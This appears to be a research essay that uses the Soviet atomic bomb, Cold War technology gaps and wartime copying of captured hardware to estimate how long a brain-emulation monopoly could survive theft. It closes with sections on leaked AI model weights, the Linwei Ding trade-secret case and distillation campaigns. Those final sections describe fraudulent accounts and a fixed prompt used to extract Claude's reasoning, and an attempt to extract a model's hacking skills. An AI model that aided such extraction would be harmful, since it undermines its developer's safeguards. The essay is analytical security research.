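The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as part of a British team. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on, and Fuchs told them how it behaved. Some of its atoms split on their own, which would make a simple bomb go off too early and fizzle. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs described this design to the Soviets in detail.

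Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, also reported on implosion, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, drew rough sketches of parts for the explosive charges. Their reports were less complete than Fuchs's, but Moscow could use them to check his. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) notes that Groves's security staff opened letters and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos but caught no spies there.

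One of the most valuable facts that Soviet spies stole was short enough to state in a sentence. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that in 1943 they reported that Western teams were working on reactors with natural uranium. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor should contain a uniform mixture of uranium and a material that slows neutrons, and had calculated that it would need enriched uranium, which they couldn't make. After the report, they reconsidered and almost immediately found the right arrangement, a lattice of separate lumps of uranium. They also learned through espionage that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

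On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States itself published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves expected his scientists to talk once they went home, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped most countries, but the Soviets used it mainly to confirm what their spies had already told them.

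The Soviets did learn something from an editing mistake. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The editors had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the missing sentence must be important.

Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. Before that, a government risked spending a fortune on something that might not work for decades, if ever. Knowing that a bomb could work probably mattered more to the Soviet programme than any stolen document, because Stalin had received secret reports for years without committing much to the project, then committed almost everything within two weeks of Hiroshima. But the end of the war also freed people and factories, and an American bomb was a threat to the Soviet Union.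 Nobody can tell how much Stalin would have spent if he had known that the bomb worked but not that a rival had it.

The secrecy of the American bomb project helped reveal it. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of well-known physicists were disappearing from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. A secret emulation project would have the same problem if it hired from a field of only a few hundred specialists.

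The Soviets also had excellent physicists. Before the German invasion, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had built on a paper published in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. Holloway believes that they and their colleagues could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. The Soviet project repeated the stolen work rather than simply trusting it, and most of the scientists learned only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed that much of the material had come from spies. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his ideas, and acquired a reputation for remarkable intuition. By 1955 the same scientists had tested a powerful hydrogen bomb based on a principle that Holloway believes they worked out themselves. An emulation thief with a team like this could soon improve on what it had stolen.

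### How much time did espionage save?

Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project fall between six months and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Burr credits Soviet intelligence as a whole with saving a year or two. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's less precise estimate as "months or even years".

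The estimates differ partly because some cover only Fuchs and others cover all the spies. Some of the witnesses also had an interest in the answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, which angered the scientists who had worked on it, and they published secret records to show how much they had done themselves. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time the spying saved, because the Soviets repeated so much of the work.

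The answer also depends on what was delaying the project. A bomb design is no use until there is plutonium. If Soviet designers working alone could have finished by 1949, when the plutonium was ready, Fuchs's description of the bomb saved them effort but no time. The earlier tip about reactors might then have mattered more. But they would have learned about reactors and plutonium from the Smyth Report in August 1945 anyway, and during the war they had too little uranium to build much.

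If espionage saved the Soviets between six months and two years, their test would otherwise have come between February 1950 and August 1951, and the monopoly would have lasted 55 to 73 months instead of 49. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, who had not allowed for spies, would have been roughly right.

### A design without plutonium

The spies at Los Alamos stole from a laboratory that accounted for only 4% of American spending on the bomb, by Ord's figures. The Oak Ridge plants, which mainly enriched uranium, accounted for 60%, and Hanford, which made the plutonium, accounted for 20%. Spies also sent some information about enrichment and plutonium production, but the Soviets had to work out most of the production methods themselves and then build the plants.

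The Soviets first needed uranium. In 1945 they had no large supply and did not know where to find one. A search party that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on his experimental reactor, about as much time as many people think Fuchs saved. The Soviets did not find large deposits until 1946, in the mountains of their occupation zone in Germany. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* adds that a plutonium reactor also needed large amounts of pure graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water.

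Equipment problems then forced engineers to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year and kept the enrichment plants from producing any highly enriched uranium until 1951. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly, but even with a proven design, the bomb took them four years.

The United States kept its lead after the test ended its monopoly. According to Burr, by the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs, and it did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Around 1954 its stockpile was still about a tenth the size of the American one.

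### Which of these delays would an emulation thief face?

The table assumes a thief who takes both the emulation software and a saved emulation.

| What slowed the Soviet project | What would slow an emulation thief |
|---|---|
| Finding uranium | Getting enough processors and memory |
| Building reactors and enrichment plants | Nothing comparable, because the holder has already scanned the brain |
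| Making plutonium for every further bomb | No new material, though each extra copy needs computers to run on |
| Checking and reproducing a stolen design | Adapting the software to different hardware |
| Building aircraft to carry the bombs | Nothing comparable |
| No equivalent | Getting the emulated person to cooperate |

The Soviets stole instructions for building a bomb, but someone who stole a brain emulation would also have the finished product. The main physical obstacle would be computing hardware, and if the thief already owned enough of it, the delay could be months instead of years. Many companies and governments already run large data centres, whereas nobody in the Soviet Union of 1945 was running reactors for another purpose. If the emulation needed a computer that only its original holder had built, the thief might wait as long as Stalin did, or longer.

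A thief who took only the software would have to build scanners, just as the Soviets had to build reactors.

The holder of a monopoly on brain emulation might try to control processors, as the United States tried to control uranium. The uranium policy slowed the Soviets, but it failed because uranium was much more common than people had thought, and prospectors found it once they had a reason to look. A rival couldn't get advanced processors by prospecting, but it might have bought thousands of them before anyone thought of restricting the supply.

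### Why four years of monopoly did not become domination

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Crews stored the early bombs in parts, and a large team needed about two days to assemble one.

People disagree about whether these could have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader argued that the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with their first few weapons and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. American bombers would also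 have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

These are readers' comments rather than historical research, but the stockpile figures support the second reader. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, so it could not have quickly replaced any it used. Holloway also describes a later study from the Soviet bomb laboratory at Sarov, which found that even the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, eight years after its monopoly ended, the United States had hydrogen bombs and perhaps 5,000 weapons in all, and could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. The study was about winning a war, but a government might get its way by threatening one.

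The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He later denied saying so, then admitted it in a 1959 interview. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the implosion bomb, is famous for supposedly wanting to bomb the Soviets immediately. The remark comes from a magazine article published just after his death in 1957, which dated it to 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

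Truman did not adopt a policy of preventive war. The country was tired of fighting and was sending its soldiers home. Stalin saw this and did not expect an attack. Holloway describes Stalin's policy as building a bomb as fast as possible while showing that American bombs did not frighten him. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although he had no bomb yet.

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium mines and all dangerous atomic work. It would inspect every country and punish violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The Americans would destroy their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviets wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up their veto. The American plan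 required the Soviets to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans kept their weapons, whereas the Soviet proposal required the Americans to disarm on trust. The two sides never reached an agreement. According to Holloway, Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him.

The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin. Burr writes that having a bomb made him more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Soviet test also helped persuade American officials to call for massive military spending. A monopoly can apparently make a rival more cautious without giving its holder anything close to control of the world.

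The number of useful workers an emulation project could run would matter as much as the number of months its monopoly lasted. The Americans spent much of their monopoly slowly producing material for more bombs. An emulation project could start copying workers at once, and they might also think faster than people. But the project might be a company with no army, and its government could take it over. KatjaGrace similarly argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group within the bomb project would have found that hard.

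### How far can one case go?

The Soviet bomb shows that a rich and powerful state can lose a monopoly to a much poorer one within about four years, though not that four years is typical. Stalin was unusually ruthless, and the Soviet Union had been an American ally until just before the monopoly mattered, which made some scientists readier to help it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that others spied because they thought it dangerous for any one nation to hold such a weapon alone. An emulation project could employ people with the same worry about its technology, but nobody can predict how many would act on it.

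Ord warns that future technologies may come from competing companies or open research instead of secret wartime programmes, and may not be weapons. A company that sells emulated workers might be unable to hide its success, and its rivals might be willing to buy the technology rather than steal it. Those rivals would also have less reason than Stalin had to devote a large part of a country's economy to catching up.

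Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Americans, who took about three and a half years. Later bomb builders knew that it was possible and could read the Smyth Report, so lack of information was not their only problem. For emulation, this is reassuring only if a rival has to build its own scanners or wait for better computers. The nuclear case offers little guidance on a thief who could make a thousand copies of a stolen emulated person, because nobody has ever done that with a stolen atomic bomb.

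## How quickly did other closely guarded technologies spread?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six technologies that both superpowers considered important and estimated, very roughly, how long the second superpower took to match the first in each. The 49 months of the American nuclear monopoly are the first entry. The dates below fit his estimates, and the last column shows how some of the estimates change under a different definition.

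| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap | Another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, counting a simpler Soviet bomb |
| Satellite launch | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, if the person must orbit the earth |
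| Intercontinental missile in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | USSR first by 15 months, counting long-range test flights |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | Also 60 months, counting test flights |

Bostrom concedes that the gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The fusion bomb is the hardest case to judge. In November 1952 the United States exploded the first two-stage device, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel. It weighed over 70 tons and needed its own refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 was small enough for an aircraft, but it was a fission bomb surrounded by layers of fusion fuel, and its designers could not make it much more powerful. Bostrom's table lists 1953 as the Soviet date, but his 36-month gap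 fits only the two-stage Soviet bomb of November 1955. If the standard is a two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft, the Soviet Union was first by six months, because the Americans did not drop one until May 1956.

People would argue about emulations in the same way. A rival might run a slow, forgetful copy of a person years before it had one that could hold down a job. The early copy would end the monopoly, but the holder's customers might not care until the rival had the more capable one.

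The six gaps have a median of 20 months and a mean of about 26 months. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. Shulman (2011) had already argued that gaps between leading powers could be long enough to matter a great deal if AI sped up research so much that the leader could make its monopoly permanent.

But the shortest gaps are almost no evidence of how long copying takes. The Americans launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, the first one, because they had announced their own programme in 1955 and were nearly ready. Independent projects can also finish close together by luck. Adding projects shortens the average gap between the first two to finish, but by less than one might expect. If finishing times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, that gap is 27 months with two projects and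 13 months with ten.

### When a rival had the real thing

Wartime and early Cold War cases are better evidence about copying, because in several of them we know when a rival first obtained the original.

The cavity magnetron is a copper block, small enough to hold in one hand, that generates powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. It made radar compact and precise enough for aircraft. British physicists built their first in February 1940, and that September the scientist Henry Tizard led a mission to Washington that gave one to the Americans. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories X-rayed it and found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed six. They telephoned England and learned that the designer had tried several versions and the mission had brought an unusual one. Bell had working copies before the end of the year.

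Germany got its magnetron from a British bomber it shot down near Rotterdam, three nights after the British first used the new radar over Germany on the night of 30 January 1943. British commanders had worried about this because the magnetron's copper block would probably survive a crash. German engineers rebuilt the captured set, and by early 1944 their night fighters carried receivers that could home in on the bombers' radar. However, the first German fighter radar built around a copied magnetron did not enter service until the spring of 1945. The Germans were slower than Bell partly because they could not telephone the designer, as Bell's engineers could. Germany was also losing the war, and Allied bombs had destroyed some of the equipment its engineers were studying.

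| Technology and recipient | How it spread | Acquired | Copy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetron, United States | Deliberate sharing | September 1940 | Working before the end of 1940 | Under 4 months |
| Magnetron, Germany | Capture | February 1943 | In service in spring 1945 | Over 2 years |
| B-29 bomber, Soviet Union | Seizure after emergency landings | July 1944 | First flight in May 1947 | 34 months |
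| V-2 rocket, Soviet Union | Transfer of hardware and experts | July 1945 | First successful flight in October 1948 | 39 months |
| Nene jet engine, Soviet Union | Sale | Winter of 1946–47 | In production fighters by the end of 1948 | About 2 years |

The Soviets had three nearly intact B-29s by the end of 1944, after American crews bombing Japan landed near Vladivostok. Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945, and his engineers took one aircraft apart. The Americans had specified its aluminium sheets in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled metal in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for many parts and check that the result was neither too weak nor too heavy. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew 23 months after the order.

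The Soviets had both German factories and German specialists to help them copy the V-2, the German ballistic missile. The Americans had taken the leading designers and enough parts for about a hundred rockets before handing over the area around the main factory in July 1945. The Soviets hired the specialists who remained, and in October 1946 they forcibly moved many of them to the Soviet Union. They launched rockets assembled from German parts a year later, and their own version a year after that.

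Britain needed export earnings, so its government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell its latest jet engine, the Nene, to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15, which was fighting American aircraft over Korea by November 1950. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano points out that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it earns more when more people use it. War can change this, since a sale may strengthen an enemy. A company with a monopoly on emulation would also be tempted to sell. It would do better to sell the emulations' finished work and keep the files, but a big enough customer might insist on running the emulations on its own computers.

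Those who copied the bomber, the rocket and the jet engine had complete working examples and still took two or three years, nearly all of it spent on manufacturing. Three captured B-29s could fly straight away, but building a fourth required a new bomber industry. A thief with a working emulation and spare computers could make another in the time it takes to copy a file. Like the atomic bomb, these cases therefore probably overstate the delay for a thief who takes a complete emulation, though perhaps not for one who takes only the software.

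### Secrets that lasted

China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. Production may have begun around 3000 BC, and the authorities made it a capital crime to export silkworms or reveal how to raise them. Around AD 300, according to a story that Bostrom doubts, a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft. Byzantium learned to make silk in the sixth century. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans did not work out how to make it until the eighteenth century.

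Silk resembles brain emulation in that the most important thing to steal could be multiplied afterward. A few silkworm eggs could start an industry, and monks supposedly carried some to Byzantium in a hollow stick. The secret lasted so long mostly because few outsiders could reach the silk-growing regions, and the Romans who bought the cloth had little idea how anyone made it. Neither distance nor ignorance would protect an emulation project whose rivals read the same journals.

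Wartime codebreaking is a more recent example. Polish mathematicians first broke the German military's Enigma cipher in December 1932 and kept this within a small circle until July 1939, when they shared their methods with Britain and France. Thousands of people then worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park in England, but the British public did not learn of this work until 1974. The codebreaking was useful only while the Germans trusted their machines, so the British were careful about how they used the intelligence. They warned Stalin of the German invasion in 1941 without telling him how they knew, and he did not believe them.

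Even so, one of the codebreakers, John Cairncross, was passing decrypted messages to Moscow. Britain kept the secret from Germany and the newspapers, but not from the Soviet Union. A government that used emulations only as intelligence analysts might hide them as Britain hid its codebreakers, but a company that rented them out could not.

Public-key cryptography is the closest case to pure software. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so someone has to deliver it safely beforehand. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, based on the difficulty of finding the prime factors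 of a large number, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of it secret.

The academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method, which became known as RSA. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret for over two decades, until 1997, but it was the only party with the idea for less than seven years, and the only one with a practical method for about three and a half. As far as anyone knows, nobody stole anything, so better security would not have extended GCHQ's lead.

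Cocks's discovery was mathematics that one clever person could do in an evening. Finding the rules for how human neurons learn will probably take years of experiments, and using them requires a scan. An emulation project could therefore expect to stay ahead of independent researchers for longer than GCHQ did.

### Have complex machines become harder to copy?

Most of the copying so far involved technology from the 1940s. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are so complicated that a rival can steal the designs and still fail to build them. It compares Germany's copying of a British battleship with China's attempt to match an American fighter.

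Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had comparable ships within three to five years, even though it had only about a decade of experience building modern warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells hit, against 2.3% of German ones.

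China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy was growing much faster than Germany's had, it could buy foreign technology, and its hackers had taken large amounts of American data. Gilli and Gilli judge that, two decades later, its fighter was still inferior to the American F-22.

The first of their two reasons is absorptive capacity, the economists' term for the laboratories, factories, test sites and trained people a country needs before it can use what it has learned. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The Soviets obtained information about quiet American submarine propellers from the Walker spy ring but could not make them, because Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough. Bostrom uses cyclists to make a related point: they save effort by riding close behind a leader but get no shelter if they fall too far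 back.

Their other reason is tacit knowledge. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a defector could carry away only a fragment of what they knew. On the earlier F-117, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the aircraft visible to radar. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank, because few records existed and most of the experienced staff had left.

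Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, objects to Gilli and Gilli's choice of cases. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he points out that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison, because they also combine existing parts, and China has mastered them better than stealth. If he is right, Gilli and Gilli may have compared an easy old technology with a hard new one, so their comparison does not necessarily show that copying in general has become harder.

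The Soviets could also solve their propeller problem by buying tools, which was cheaper than building an industry to make them. In the early 1980s they illegally bought precision milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with control systems from a Norwegian company. Analysts disagree about how much this equipment quietened Soviet submarines, but lacking a tool can be only a temporary obstacle if someone is willing to sell it.

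Gilli and Gilli accept that espionage can help. In an article for The Washington Post, they note that the last 10% of the work on the F-117 accounted for an estimated 40% of the cost, so the right stolen detail could be decisive for a country that had nearly finished. Their main example of what remained hard was the jet engine, where a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Soviet engineers had copied a whole jet engine for the MiG-15 in about two years, but the engine's design dated from 1944. In another paper, Gilli and Gilli say that the difficulty applies especially to ships and aircraft meant to operate against capable opponents.

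A copy can also be useful without matching the original. A witness in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* said that most Chinese weapons were not as good as the best Western ones but were cheaper and good enough for many buyers. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* reports that most Western analysts believe Chinese J-10C fighters and missiles shot down several Indian aircraft in 2025, including at least one French-made Rafale. This makes the remaining gap look less important, though it doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli, because the J-10C is not a stealth fighter.

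"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" measures how long a rival took to match the original's performance, but a monopoly, as defined earlier, ends as soon as the rival has any working version. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017, so by this definition the F-22's monopoly lasted 12 years, though the Americans still had a lead afterward. That is three times as long as the nuclear monopoly, despite espionage.

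### A jet engine or a file?

How much of this applies to emulation depends on what the thief took. Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by a former American defence secretary and his coauthors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But everything the holder's computers need to run a saved emulation must already be written down. The holder's staff may have spent years learning which settings work, but those settings are now in the file. Copying a file also avoids the errors of a tenth of a millimetre that can arise in manufacturing. If the software runs on the thief's machines, the copied person will think just as well as the original.

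The comparison with the jet engine is strongest when software depends on particular hardware. The F-22's 1.7 million lines of code would be of little use to someone without an F-22. Gilli and Gilli point out that software follows no visible law of physics, so outsiders struggle to work out its behaviour by inspection. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one reader asked why a government that had a rival's AI code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the code might depend on the rival's particular computers, and that the government might not realise for some time that its own approach was losing. That last problem wouldn't delay a thief who set out to steal an emulation, but it could delay a state whose spies had been collecting everything and whose scientists didn't believe brain scanning would work.

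A thief could run a stolen emulation like any other copied file, but maintaining and improving it would take expertise, as it does with jet engines. If the emulated person started having seizures after three months of continuous running, the holder's engineers may have seen this before and know which part of the model to adjust. The thief's engineers would have to search for the fault in a program they didn't write, modelling a brain that nobody fully understands. They would also struggle to scan someone new, move to the next generation of processors or make their emulations run faster. An emulation of one of the holder's engineers could supply much of the missing knowledge, if that person was willing to help.

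For these reasons, the Chinese fighter is weak evidence that a monopoly would survive the theft of a working emulation, but fairly good evidence that a lead might. It is much more relevant to a thief who has only designs for scanners, because cutting and imaging a whole brain without losing a slice is physical work in which tiny mistakes add up. The gap between closed and open AI models is a closer comparison than any aircraft for software that is ready to run.

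### The races nobody remembers

Bostrom's six gaps come from contests between two superpowers that spent enormous sums to keep up with each other. Gaps were far longer when rivals had less reason to hurry. In an example from his own table, the Soviet Union and the United States both put people into space in 1961, but no third country did so until China in 2003. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, first in 1969. It also had stealth aircraft in service by 1983, 34 years before China's J-20 made China the second country to do so. A list that started with these cases would make monopolies look as if they usually last for decades.

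A technology race can also end because one side gives up. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. When the states learn each other's abilities, they compete less if those abilities are far apart, and cut corners on safety to win if they are close. A state that abandons its project leaves the leader with a long monopoly, but historians are unlikely to describe such a case as a race. A government that gave up on its own emulation research might still try to steal the leader's results, and would have more reason to.

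The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that we remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't. With such technologies, we can date when the first and second countries got them and measure the gap. Most other technologies improve gradually and spread in many versions, so nobody can say when the second country caught up. These tend to be missing from lists like Bostrom's, whether they spread quickly or slowly.

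Secrets that nobody has revealed are missing too. If GCHQ had never released its papers, historians would date RSA to 1977 and would not know that there had been a monopoly. Intelligence agencies may have discovered other methods decades ago and still be keeping them secret. Leaving these out makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Adding just one secret that has lasted 30 years so far to Bostrom's six gaps would raise the mean from 26 months to 73, although the median would rise only from 20 to 36.

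Some monopolies may also have ended earlier than they appear to have, because a successful theft can go undetected. For years after the war, British officials could have believed that they had kept their codebreaking secret from Moscow, although Soviet spies had reported it during the war.

Collecting more cases can't correct for all this, because the most informative ones are hidden. Which group emulation would belong to depends on how it was used. If a company sold the work of emulated people at a profit, large firms and governments would know that emulation worked and have strong reasons to want it, as the superpowers did with bombs and missiles. The natural comparison would then be the gaps of a few months to five years. A government that secretly ran a few emulations, in a field everyone else had written off, might be in GCHQ's position and could keep the technology to itself until somebody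 else had the same idea.

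## What has happened to AI model weights that developers meant to keep?

AI model weights are the closest thing to a saved emulation that anyone has yet tried to keep secret. They are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable code and hardware. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the resulting files costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

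Some developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares this to renting a car without permission to look at the engine. Other developers release open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer can't take an open model back or control what people do with it. A leak makes a private model open without the developer's consent.

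As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's best weights. But lesser models have leaked, an employee has taken confidential documents, and imitators have copied some of the abilities of developers' models.

### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan.

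The largest model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they took up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta had already published the code for running the models, so anyone who downloaded the files was like a thief who had both the emulation software and a saved emulation. Within about another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released a program that ran the smallest model on a laptop, so the set-up time was a matter of days.

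That March, researchers at Stanford University improved the smallest LLaMA model for less than $600. They had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained LLaMA on them. In their own small test, the result did about as well as the OpenAI model. Stanford could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately, but after the leak anybody could do the same work.

Meta lost control over who used LLaMA after the leak, but it had no monopoly to lose because it was not ahead of its competitors. Two American senators wrote to its chief executive in June to complain about the risks. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done this without the leak.

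In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that the site remove the model.

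Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders. A company that let customers run emulations on their own computers would take the same risk. But neither company had handed out the best model in the world, and a developer would presumably be more careful with such a model. The leaks are therefore better evidence of how quickly people start using leaked files than of how often the most valuable files leak.

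### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents rather than weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

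While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. According to a Zhisuan document, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China.

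In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

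On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as replying that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

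Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but Ding's lawyers told the court that the company was defunct. They had reason to play down what he had gained, since they were seeking a lighter sentence. Even so, the case looks like the Soviet Union's problem when it had a bomb design but no plutonium. Someone with Google's documents would still have to get thousands of chips, make them work together and train a model.

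Ding copied files for nearly a year and stayed at Google for months afterward. An emulation engineer who copied files that slowly could take a great deal. We can't tell from this case how far a richer company would have got with the same documents, because prosecutors charged Ding only about a year after he founded Zhisuan.

### Imitation through a model's answers

Rivals can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker one to produce similar answers. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that this need not involve the original's code or weights. The method is common and often legitimate, since many companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

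Some AI companies have accused competitors of training on their models' output without permission. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model called R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing the same with its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer.

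Anthropic published much larger figures on 10 September and named seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives totals for four of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, and trained its Qwen models on the results |
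| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passed on requests that reached it through other companies' programming tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning through a rotating set of accounts |

The four totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the periods and companies differ, so the ratio is not a growth rate.

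The imitators wanted the reasoning because it teaches a model much more than the answer alone, just as a student who sees every step of a solution can apply the method to other problems. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Alibaba's 3,500 or more accounts all used the same fixed instruction to extract Claude's reasoning, which is how Anthropic connected them. Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found it too well defended and switched to an older one.

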